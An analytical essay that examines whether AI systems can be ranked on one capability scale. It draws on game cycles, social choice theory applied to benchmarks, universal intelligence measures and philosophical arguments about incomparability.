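The pattern does not hold for every contest. In Blotto, a game theorists use to study how rivals divide forces between battlefields, the groups kept growing as play got stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that people enjoy games in which practice brings steady progress, and that such games have the spinning-top shape. Contests between AI systems need not resemble games people play for fun, so they may not have this shape.

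Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated a chain of successors. They began with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all the real games, while large enough populations reached the strongest players in almost all the experiments. Testing a new system against a varied set of earlier ones can therefore prevent some false progress, but a short list of recent rivals may not be enough.

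I think the KataGo attacker is compatible with the narrow top, because the strongest players may seldom form cycles with one another and still be vulnerable to a weak player trained against them. Wang and colleagues note that, if Go becomes more transitive as skill increases, comparisons involving KataGo should be mostly transitive. But the attacker is a weak player in general, and the spinning-top study guarantees only that a stronger group does at least as well on average as a weaker one, so individual upsets are still possible.

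Related evidence comes from human chess. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used more than a billion online games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and found that players' ratings improved more slowly at levels where non-transitivity was higher. This correlation doesn't establish that cycles slow players' progress.

*JiangJun* (2023) examined more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most non-transitivity at middle ratings. That agrees with the spinning top, but middle ratings often have the most players as well. A larger sample could produce larger groups even if those players were no more prone to cycles.

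### Language models in games

The Go, chess and Xiangqi results date from 2018 to 2024 and concern humans or programs built for particular games. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found few studies that measure cycles between language models in games, though others may exist.

In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to count such cycles. They had 20 language models play five board games, with every pair meeting three times in each game. For each game, they drew an arrow from the winner of each best-of-three series to the loser, then used a computer search to count closed loops.

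| Game | Loops counted | Models in the largest loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 93 | 17 |
| Chess | 8 | 6 |
| Reversi | 79 | 17 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 79 | 19 |
| A game whose rules the two models negotiated | 93 | 19 |

Three games per pair are too few to support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that a model's ability does not carry over from one opponent to another. Suppose three models have a true order, and the better model in each pair wins 60% of games. It then wins a best-of-three series about 65% of the time, and the three series results form a cycle about 23% of the time, compared with 25% for three equally good models. With 20 equally good models and no draws, chance alone would produce 285 three-member cycles on average.

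The main analysis does not compare the loop counts with a chance level. Also, two models cannot each move first equally often in three games, which matters in a game like Gomoku, where moving first is an advantage. The low count for chess is hard to interpret because most chess games ended in draws, which add no arrows. Some of the loops may be real cycles, but the counts are not enough to identify which ones.

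Poker offers a much larger sample. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models play 20,000 hands of two-player poker against each opponent. To reduce the effect of luck, the models played each deal twice, swapping cards and seats the second time.

GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent, so it was clearly the best poker model in this set and cannot belong to a cycle. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin in average winnings, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. If each 100-hand session counts as one match, each pair played 200 matches and the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so luck could easily explain the 55% result but not the 65% one.

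An upset of this kind is not enough to make a cycle. GPT-5 mini lost to all seven of its other opponents, so a cycle would exist if Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat any of those seven. It beat neither GPT-5.2, which beat everyone, nor o3, which lost only to GPT-5.2, so five possible opponents remain. Overall winnings don't show whether Gemini beat any of these five, because a model can win most of its matches narrowly and lose a few heavily. Grok 4 came third in winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

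Developers of game leaderboards still rate AI models on a single scale. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines results from ten games into one rating per model, using the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same mathematical form as Elo. The system gives each game equal total weight and also rates models separately on each game.

To save money, the system schedules fewer games between two models once their fitted ratings clearly separate them. Across the eight game types without teams, this cut the number of games by about 62%. But it could also hide a cycle, because fitted ratings depend on results against other opponents too. Elo placed AlphaGo's policy-network version above the value-network version even though the policy-network version lost 70% of their games. With enough results against other players, such a scheduler could treat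 that order as settled and schedule fewer of the games that contradict it.

### Does a cycle concern ability at all?

One might object that a cycle is about winning against particular opponents, whereas capability is more general. This objection seems plausible for the KataGo attacker, which relies on one trick and loses to amateurs. Hardly anyone would call it a better Go player than KataGo, and Wang and colleagues agree that it is "not a generally capable policy".

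The reply is that a contest measures the ability to win. Elo ratings use only wins, draws and losses. If KataGo's wins against strong players count as evidence of its ability, its losses to the attacker must count too.

Both sides have a point, because "ability" can mean a system's average result or its worst result. KataGo's average result against ordinary players is excellent, but its worst result is poor, as is the attacker's. Both measures give each system a single number, so neither can produce a cycle. But how informative a worst result is depends on how thoroughly people have searched for opponents that can beat the system. Before the attackers appeared, KataGo's users had little reason to expect this weakness.

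A program's average win rate depends on its opponents. Among the three Go programs, the policy-network version has the best average if nearly all the opponents are copies of Zen, because it wins every game against Zen. If nearly all are policy-network versions, the value-network version comes first with about 70%. If nearly all are value-network versions, Zen comes first with about 60%. None of the three relies on a single trick to win, so the objection that a win is just an exploit doesn't apply to these results. Anyone who says that one of the programs has more general ability has to specify which opponents count, and how much.

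## How do uneven abilities produce cycles?

Uneven abilities make systems incomparable, but they don't produce a cycle by themselves, because dominance between ability profiles is never circular. A cycle also requires some way of picking one winner per pair from several abilities. An evaluator can count the tasks on which each system leads, or an opponent can steer a match towards one ability and away from another. Both kinds of cycle arise from the same profiles that make systems incomparable, which is the main reason people confuse the two failures.

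### Counting tasks

Suppose three systems take three tests.

| System | Coding | Translation | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Y | 40 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Z | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 |

Each system scores higher than each of the others on at least one test, so none dominates another. The majority-of-tasks rule ranks one system above another if it scores higher on more tasks, and this gives a winner for every pair. Y scores higher than X on translation and mathematics, X scores higher than Z on coding and translation, and Z scores higher than Y on coding and mathematics, so the rankings form a cycle.

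The cycle comes from counting how many tests each side wins, which ignores the size of each lead. Y is 20 points ahead of X on two tests and 40 points behind on the third, and the other two pairs balance in the same way, so averaging the same nine scores gives a three-way tie.

Giving some tasks more votes than others removes the cycle only if one task has at least half of the votes. Y stays above X as long as coding has less than half, X stays above Z as long as mathematics has less than half, and Z stays above Y as long as translation has less than half. If one task has more than half, its ranking alone decides every comparison.

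Under this rule, the systems in a three-member cycle must all be incomparable with one another. If A dominates B and B ranks above C, then A outscores C on every task where B does, so A also ranks above C and there is no cycle. A cycle also requires at least three tasks, because with only two, a system that leads on more tasks than its rival must dominate that rival.

### Condorcet, McGarvey and Arrow

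The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this pattern in 1785 for three voters and three candidates. Each voter ranks the candidates consistently, but the majority prefers the first candidate to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In the example above, the tasks are the voters and the systems are the candidates. Coding gives the order X, Z, Y; mathematics gives Z, Y, X; and translation gives Y, X, Z. These are the same cyclic order with different starting points. If the ranking on each task were random, there would be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations, and 12 of them, or one in 18, would form a cycle.

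In 1953 David McGarvey proved that voting can produce any pattern of pairwise results. If each task counts as a voter, his construction uses two tasks for each pair of systems. Suppose A should rank above B, and the other systems are C, D and E. One task gives the order A, B, C, D, E and the other gives E, D, C, A, B. Both put A above B, but they disagree about every other pair, so those votes cancel. Adding two such tasks for every pair produces the whole pattern. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so 90 tasks are enough for any pattern.

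Three Go programs that beat one another in a circle can produce exactly the same table of winners as three systems that each lead the next on most tasks, with the last leading the first. Nobody can tell from the table alone whether the cycle came from direct play or from comparing results across tasks.

The difficulty goes beyond majority voting. In 1950, the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining two or more rankings of at least three options into one can meet all five of the following conditions. The rule must accept every possible combination of rankings, and its result must be complete and transitive. If A ranks above B on every task, A must rank above B in the result. The order of A and B in the result must depend only on how those two rank on each task. No single task may determine every comparison.

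Each familiar rule violates at least one condition. Majority voting can give an intransitive result, and ranking by coding alone makes the overall ranking depend on only one task. Averaging each system's ranks across tasks violates the fourth condition, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Gordienko and colleagues found an example of this last problem in HELM, a Stanford University project that runs many language models on the same tests. They ranked 15 models on world-history questions by average position on accuracy, response time and answer length, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down the speed ranking but not GPT-3.5. Adding one model reversed the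 order of at least two existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects the researchers checked.

Under the majority-of-tasks rule, adding a new model cannot change how two existing models compare. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the comparison between two models depends only on their own results. The trade-off is that these pairwise comparisons can form a cycle.

Arrow's theorem does not cover an average of raw scores, because the average uses the size of each lead as well as the order. Using the sizes lets it avoid both cycles and reversals caused by adding a new system. But it also requires fixing how many points on one task count as much as a point on another.

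### Rankings that fit on a line

Arrow's first condition is very demanding because it covers every possible combination of rankings, and a real benchmark doesn't produce all of them. In 1948 Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, identified a large class of combinations in which majority voting never cycles.

Rankings are single-peaked if the systems can be placed on one line so that each ranking has a single high point and falls on both sides of it. Language models arranged by size might fit this description. The smallest model would rank highest on speed, and a large or middle-sized one might rank highest on accuracy.

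The proof assumes an odd number of tasks and no ties. We mark each task's top system on the line and call the system at the middle mark M. More than half of the tasks have their high point at M or to its left, and these tasks all rank M above any system to its right. The same argument works for systems to its left, so M ranks above each other system on more than half of the tasks. Removing M and repeating the argument gives the second system, then the third, until the ranking is complete.

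On HELM's questions about human ageing, Gordienko and colleagues found three OpenAI models that fit on such a line. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 was the most accurate at 85.7%, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. None dominated another. The June version belongs in the middle of the line because it came second on both accuracy and speed. It beat each of the others on two of the three measures, so it ranked first overall. GPT-3.5 ranked second and the most accurate model ranked last.

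These three models are just as incomparable as X, Y and Z, but they form no cycle. With three systems, rankings are single-peaked when at least one system never comes last. In the earlier example, Y comes last on coding, Z on translation and X on mathematics, so no ordering of the three along a line makes the rankings single-peaked.

Black's condition is sufficient but not necessary for transitive majority comparisons. Gordienko and colleagues also examined the OpenML comparison of seven classifiers described earlier. None of the 80 data sets gave single-peaked rankings, but the majority comparisons were still transitive on 40 of them.

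### Cycles among accuracy, time and length

Their clearest language-model cycle comes from the formal-logic questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 ranks above Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 ranks above GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 ranks above GPT-4 on time and length.

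The pattern matches X, Y and Z, but only one of the three votes measures accuracy. GPT-3.5 ranks above a model that is 25 percentage points more accurate because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter. An answer in a multiple-choice exam is a single letter, which takes up one byte, so the difference in length probably comes from stray spaces and punctuation. On accuracy alone, the three models have a clear order. I would call this a rather artificial cycle in a purchasing decision more than a cycle in capability.

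The finding of cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers searched for them. In each subject, they tried every group of three measures from a list of six with every group of three models with complete results. With 22 models, that gives up to 30,800 combinations per subject, and a subject counted if even one combination produced a cycle. The result shows that cycles are easy to find when the measures include speed and length, but not that a typical comparison contains one.

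A separate analysis by Gordienko and colleagues gives a better idea of how often cycles occur. They combined 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of measures, drawn from four versions of accuracy plus time and length, across all 57 subjects, for a total of 198,702 cases. Majority voting was transitive in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The choice of measures made a large difference, for example among the cases with three measures.

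| Measures that voted | Cases with a transitive majority |
|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two versions of accuracy, plus time or length | 99.94% |
| One version of accuracy, plus time and length | 80.84% |

The four versions of accuracy differ only in how strictly they treat the formatting of an answer. If two of three voters always agree, they are the majority on every pair, and the third voter can't create a cycle. The overall figure of 93.65% is therefore due in good part to repetition among the measures, and 80.84% is a better guide to measures that conflict. The absence of cycles in the top row is weak evidence about separate abilities, because its three measures are ways of scoring the same answers.

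*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found a similar result when it compared four models on one financial benchmark, treating 45 scoring policies as voters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above each of the other three, and there were no cycles.

Cycles can still arise when cost is not one of the criteria. Gordienko and colleagues also compared six classifiers on 63 data sets from another collection, PMLB, using accuracy and two measures of robustness to corrupted data. The majority comparisons contained a cycle on 12 of the data sets, about a fifth.

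Cycles are also more likely with more systems, because a larger set has more places for one to appear. With three measures on HELM, majorities were transitive in 98.3% of cases with three models but only 80.0% with nine. For random rankings, the figures were 94.4% and 14.2%. Under its assumptions, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches certainty as people rank more of a model's answers. The claim that a long leaderboard contains a cycle is therefore weak without a count of the cycles or the names of the systems involved.

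### Tasks as voters

Studies that give each task a vote address uneven abilities more directly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to several existing sets of results, including one for eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games. The programs ranked in a different order on every game, but the majority comparisons between them produced no cycles. They formed a complete ranking with a single tie, between two programs that each outscored the other on 27 games.

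The researchers then added human scores and a player that moved at random. The human scores came first on 19 games, more than any program's, but ranked only seventh of ten by majority, and there was still no cycle. Very uneven abilities can therefore produce a clear majority order, though that order may hide much of the unevenness.

Language models gave similar results near the top of the table. Lanctot and colleagues used AgentBench, which tests models on eight practical tasks such as shopping online and using a database. Of its 25 models, the top six formed a strict order and all ranked above the other 19. On 39 tests from HELM, the top ten models were in order except for one tie, though some models had not taken every test.

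Two of the other data sets do contain cycles. One had 150 trained agents and 46 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. When the agents had a single attempt at each task, every agent had at least one other ranked above it, which guarantees a cycle. With two, three, five or eight attempts, one agent ranked above all the others, so there was no cycle at the top.

The second case involves seven prompts for getting a language model to summarize descriptions of tourist destinations, with five tasks as voters. The scores reported by Lanctot and colleagues imply a cycle among the bottom three prompts, though they do not mention one. A prompt to keep whatever might interest tourists ranked above a prompt to use impressive language. The impressive-language prompt ranked above a prompt to give plain facts, which ranked above the tourist prompt. Each result was three tasks to two, so one changed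 result could break the cycle. If the five rankings were random, about 7% of groups of three prompts would form a cycle. That is two or three of the 35 possible groups here, so a single cycle is not surprising.

Changing the weights given to different measures can create a cycle as well as remove one. When researchers counted eight HELM measures equally, text-davinci-002 ranked above or level with every other model. When they counted toxicity five times, and bias and fairness three times each, every model ranked below at least one other, so there must have been a cycle.

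Cycles between tasks thus seem uncommon among the leading systems in these data, though they may be more common among lower-ranked ones. The language models all date from 2023 or earlier, and current models, which have different strengths, may not give the same result.

### When the opponent decides which skill matters

Uneven abilities can lead to a cycle even in matches, which aren't decided by counting tasks, but having many skills isn't enough to produce one. Suppose a player's strength is a weighted sum of its skills, and the stronger player is always the favourite. Each player then has a single strength score, however many skills go into it, so the players form a ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about attempts to improve Elo by giving each player several ratings. If the weights on those ratings are fixed, the predictions are the same as ordinary Elo's.

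A cycle can arise if the weights depend on the opponent. Suppose X's best skill is coding, Y's is translation and Z's is mathematics. They play a game decided by one of these skills, and each player can steer it away from the opponent's best. When X plays Y, only mathematics is left, and Y leads by 60 to 40. When X plays Z, only translation is left, and X leads by 60 to 40. When Y plays Z, only coding is left, and Z leads by the same margin. So Y beats X, X beats Z, and Z beats Y.

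This is the same cycle that the majority-of-tasks rule produced, but here it doesn't depend on how an evaluator combines the scores. An evaluator who switches to averages gets three scores of 60, but Y still beats X whenever they compete.

### Three players on a circle

The extended form of Elo that Balduzzi and colleagues tested on the Go programs can describe such contests. Besides an ordinary rating r, each player has a pair of extra numbers. If A's pair is (a₁, a₂) and B's is (b₁, b₂), the natural logarithm of A's odds of beating B is

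r_A − r_B + a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

B's numbers act as weights on A's. If the players swap places, the whole expression changes sign, as it should.

In the simplest case, the disc game, all the ratings are equal and only the extra numbers matter. Three players evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 could have these positions:

- P at (1, 0)
- Q at (−0.5, 0.87)
- R at (−0.5, −0.87)

For P against Q, the formula gives 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, so P's odds of winning are about 2.4 to 1, or a 70% chance. Q has the same advantage over R, and R has the same advantage over P.

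P's first number has a weight of 0.87 against Q and −0.87 against R, so the same trait helps in one match and hurts in the other. An aggressive style might work this way if it overwhelms a slow opponent but leaves openings for one who waits to counterattack.

Weights that depend on the opponent don't always produce a cycle. On the circle, each player beats everyone in the half circle anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone in the other half. Players within a single half circle therefore form an ordinary ranking. Three players placed at random on the circle form a cycle only if no half circle contains them all, which happens with probability one in four.

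Differences in overall strength can also prevent a cycle. Suppose P's rating is one unit higher than Q's, and Q's is one unit higher than R's. P then wins 87% of its games against Q, and Q wins 87% against R. P also beats R, so there is no cycle. But P wins less often against R (76%) than against Q, even though R is weaker, and no set of ratings can reproduce that.

The cyclic component, the part of the results that ratings cannot reproduce, is exactly as large in this example as it was when the three ratings were equal. With P rated highest and R lowest, the cycle exists only while the gap between their ratings is less than 0.87 units, or about 150 Elo points. Closely matched systems are therefore more likely to show cycles than systems that differ greatly in strength, even if the cyclic component is equally large in both groups.

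### Which contests tend to cycle

A trait-performance model treats the chance that one competitor beats another as a function of their traits, such as body mass in fighting elephant seals. In *The Network HHD*, Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) assumed that each competitor's traits are drawn independently from the same population. They found that the expected size of the cyclic component depends on how many competitors there are, how many pairs can meet, and how well A's performance against B predicts A's performance against C.

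A short calculation with three players shows why the last of these matters. Let f(A,B) be the logarithm of A's odds against B. Elo ratings can reproduce the results only if f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A) = 0. Let V be the average square of one such log-odds, and let ρ be the correlation between A's results against two different opponents. Squaring the sum gives three squares, which contribute 3V on average, and three cross terms, which contribute −2ρV each because the player shared by the two matches is listed first in one and second in the other. The average square of the sum is therefore 3V(1 − 2ρ).

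The average of a square can't be negative, so ρ is at most one half. It equals one half when every player has a single strength, because half of the variation in A's results then comes from A and half from its opponents. The sum is then always zero, and ratings fit exactly. In the disc game, with players spread evenly around the circle, ρ is zero, and a win against one random opponent doesn't help predict the result of the next match.

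By the same reasoning, the cyclic component's expected share of the total squared log-odds in a full round robin of n players is (1 − 2ρ)(1 − 2/n). With ten players, that is 16% if ρ is 0.4 and 64% if ρ is 0.1. This share measures how badly ratings fit, not how many cycles there are.

Strang and colleagues also show that the cyclic component grows on average as more pairs can compete. If each new player meets only one earlier player, the matches form no loops and ratings can fit every result. Each further pairing closes a loop and adds a result that the ratings may not fit. A sparse schedule can therefore make a competition look less cyclic than it is. The researchers show that filling the gaps with random results instead overestimates how cyclic the competition is.

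The assumption that traits are independent is doubtful for AI systems, because developers borrow methods from one another and sometimes train one system specifically to defeat another. The program that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs was trained specifically to beat KataGo. Its results against KataGo did little to predict its results against other opponents, which is the condition that favours cycles. But the program was not a random draw from the population of Go programs, and an average over independent competitors can't predict how often a deliberate search for a winning opponent will succeed.

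## Can a principled weighting of tasks settle every comparison?

Dominance leaves the profiles 90/30 and 30/90 unranked, but any choice of weights puts one ahead or ties them. Their incomparability may therefore be a fact about the two systems, or it may only mean that nobody has chosen the weights. The second explanation would be convincing if one weighting were correct for all users, whatever their needs. Computer scientists have proposed such a weighting, and it covers every task that a computer could set.

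### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is any system that acts, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess, for example, is an environment that rewards a win. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1, and V(A, e) is the total reward that agent A can expect in environment e.

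The measure includes every environment that a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give environment e the weight 2^(−K(e)), where K(e) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum over all environments:

Υ(A) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(A, e)

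Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, and Legg and Hutter conclude that a preference for simple explanations is part of intelligence. Agents with this preference score higher under their weighting, at least on average.

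One example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and it can do nothing else. A basic learner gets a higher score. It usually repeats whichever action has been best rewarded after the current observation, and it acts at random a tenth of the time. Neither agent dominates the other, since Deep Blue is far better at chess, but the measure ranks them anyway. It gives every agent one number, so its ranking is complete and transitive.

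Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. The claim that every comparison has an answer in principle doesn't depend on being able to calculate the score.

The choice of weights is easier to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex. Simpler tasks are also not necessarily more useful. A translation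 agency has no reason to care more about a puzzle than about its own documents just because the puzzle has a shorter description.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, which is the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. This limits how much the weights can change, but a small change can reverse a ranking.

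Suppose coding and translation are the only two environments, and their descriptions are 10 and 12 bits long on one machine. Coding then has four times the weight of translation, so the system that scores 90 on coding and 30 on translation averages 78, while the system with the reverse scores averages 42. On a second machine the lengths are 12 and 10 bits, a change of only two bits each, and the two averages swap.

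Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines are simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be without such a restriction. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, agents that start with the right action score above 0.999 and all others score below 0.001, however well they would do elsewhere. Exchanging the two actions gives a machine that reverses the result. So for any two agents that always start with different actions, the choice of reference machine can put either one far ahead.

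The same trick works against AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on a given machine. On a different machine, its score can be close to zero while other agents score close to 1. Conversely, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. For the agent that does nothing, that machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts and gives no reward after that.

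Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is undominated over the set of all computable environments. If agents A and B would ever act differently, some environment leads them to the point where their actions first differ, then gives a reward of 1 forever for A's action and 0 for any other. A does better there, so B cannot dominate A, and the same argument with the roles swapped shows that A cannot dominate B. Adding enough tasks to a finite table can leave every system undominated, and including all computable tasks always does. Dominance then ranks no pair, and the ranking depends entirely on the weights.

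Allowing only natural reference machines would require a definition of "natural", and nobody has found a satisfactory one, though Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Markus Müller made the best-known attempt in 2010. He assigned each machine a probability of simulating each other machine, based on the length of the programs it needs to do so. He then looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but none exists.

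Another reply is to start from a trusted machine and accept only other machines that can imitate it, and be imitated by it, using short programs. Leike and Hutter answer that this only moves the problem to the choice of the trusted machine. The requirement may also fail to exclude some biased machines. A machine biased towards one agent can need as few as 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The program for the reverse direction includes a description of the favoured agent, so a bias towards a very simple agent, such as one that does nothing, adds little to its length.

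Leike and Hutter conclude that the theory behind AIXI is relative to the reference machine. They prove that extreme machines exist, but don't show how often two sensible machines would disagree about real systems. Legg and Hutter could still be right to expect the choice of machine to have minor effects. Even so, an evaluator who uses the measure has to choose a machine, and that choice sets the weights.

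### Letting environments vote

Alexander avoids numerical weights by treating each environment as a voter. An environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. He ignores the size of the lead, which he argues means little because every environment has a counterpart with all its rewards multiplied by 10,000.

Majority voting can produce cycles, and Arrow's theorem rules out every better-behaved method that doesn't give one voter all the power. But the theorem assumes finitely many voters, and there are infinitely many environments. In 1972 the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed that, with infinitely many voters, the methods that meet Arrow's other conditions correspond to ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a list of the sets of voters that count as winning, and it follows four rules:

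- The empty set does not win.
- If a set wins, every larger set that contains it wins.
- For every set, either that set or the set of all remaining voters wins.
- If two sets win, the set of voters they have in common also wins.

Agent A ranks above agent B if the environments where A earns more reward form a winning set. The two are tied if the environments where they earn equal reward form a winning set.

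This comparison is complete. The environments fall into three groups, according to whether A earns more, B earns more or they earn the same, and exactly one group wins. No two groups can both win, because they share no environments and the empty set doesn't win. If none won, then by the third rule the set of environments outside each group would win. By the fourth rule, the set of environments outside all three groups would also win, but that set is empty.

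The comparison is also transitive. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then the environments where A earns more than B form a winning set, and so do those where B earns more than C. By the fourth rule, the environments common to both sets also form a winning set. A earns more than C in each of these environments, so A ranks above C.

Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, admit that the fourth rule is highly counter-intuitive for an election and say that they impose it to get transitivity. The three tests of coding, translation and mathematics show why. Under ordinary majority voting, coding and translation together win, and so do coding and mathematics. The fourth rule would then make coding, the only test in both pairs, win alone.

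When the number of environments is finite, a single environment always decides every comparison. Repeated use of the fourth rule shows that the environments common to all winning sets form a winning set, so there must be at least one such environment, e. The set of all environments except e doesn't win, because e belongs to every winning set. By the third rule, e then wins alone and so decides every comparison. On any actual benchmark, Alexander's method therefore amounts to picking one task and ignoring the rest.

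With infinitely many environments, there are ultrafilters, called free, in which no single environment decides the ranking. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one, so an evaluator could never write down the ranking rule. Testing could not reveal the ranking either, because no finite set of environments decides it. The results on any finite benchmark, even one with a million tasks, could all be reversed without changing the ranking.

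The definition also leaves the comparison between specialists unsettled. Suppose infinitely many environments involve coding and the rest, also infinitely many, involve translation. One agent is better in every coding environment and the other in every translation environment. The coder ranks higher under the free ultrafilters for which the coding environments are a winning set, and the translator ranks higher under the others. Alexander accepts this, suggesting that different ultrafilters may measure different types of intelligence, and he regards the disagreement as a point in favour of having a family of comparisons.

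The method never ranks a dominated agent above the one that dominates it, but one of his theorems about teams implies that it can rank the two as equal. Suppose a third agent copies the coder when the first observation shows a coding job and copies the translator otherwise. This agent dominates both specialists. But if the coding environments form a winning set, it ties with the coder, because the two earn the same in those environments.

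### Gaps and small improvements

Both methods give a complete ranking only after somebody makes a choice that the method doesn't justify. This doesn't prove that no better method exists. Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in ordinary comparisons such as "better" and "cleverer". Hans Kamp gave an example in 1975 that is close to the case of the two specialists. Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at mathematical problems, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two abilities when deciding who is cleverer. This section applies these philosophers' arguments to AI benchmarks, which they were not writing about.

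Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, argued in the 1980s that for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equal. The main support for this view is the small-improvement argument. Call the 90/30 system the coder and the 30/90 system the translator, and suppose that an upgrade takes the coder to 91/31.

1. The coder is not more capable overall than the translator, and the translator is not more capable than the coder.
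2. The upgraded coder is more capable than the original coder.
3. The upgraded coder is still not more capable than the translator.

If the original coder and the translator were equally capable, anything more capable than one would be more capable than the other. The upgraded coder is more capable than the original by the second premise, so it would also be more capable than the translator, which contradicts the third premise. The two original systems are therefore not equally capable, and by the first premise neither is more capable than the other.

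When applied to dominance, the same reasoning is simple arithmetic, but here the first and third premises are judgements about overall capability. Someone committed to equal weights will reject the third premise, because the upgraded coder averages 61 and the translator 60. The argument persuades only people who think one extra point on each test is too little to settle which system is more capable. Many people do think so, and they would say the same if the translator were upgraded instead.

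Applied to "more capable", Raz's view implies that a complete leaderboard sometimes shows an order that doesn't exist. More testing would not establish one, since the scores in the example are already exact.

Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but draws a different conclusion from it. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) denies that any valuable things are incomparable and argues that they can be compared in more ways than people suppose. In her later work, she holds that two items may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

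Chang argues for parity in small steps. The coder, at 90/30, is clearly more capable than a system at 30/30. The weaker system's translation score then rises one point at a time until the system matches the translator at 30/90. Chang holds that such a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. The coder must then be comparable with the translator, and since it is not better, worse or equal, a fourth relation, parity, must hold between them. Dominance violates Chang's principle at the first step, because the coder dominates 30/30 but not 30/31. Her argument therefore needs a notion of overall capability beyond dominance.

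On Chang's view, an evaluator could make the positive finding that two systems are on a par. But a capability scale could not represent this finding. Equal scores would mean the systems were tied, and a small improvement to one system breaks a tie but need not end parity. In order theory, systems on a par are still incomparable, because neither is at least as capable as the other.

### Vagueness

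Arguments by small steps are risky. Removing one hair never seems to make a person bald, yet removing enough does. The philosopher and economist John Broome argued in 1997 that apparent gaps in comparisons are cases of vagueness.

An all-rounder that has the same score on both tests is less capable than the 90/30 coder if it scores 30/30, and more capable if it scores 90/90. In between there is a range where neither seems to be ahead. If this range were a real gap, then within it "the all-rounder is more capable" and "the coder is more capable" would both be false. But the upper edge of the range is surely blurred, since no single extra point makes the all-rounder more capable. Somewhere near that edge, it is false that the coder is more capable, but neither true nor false that the all-rounder is.

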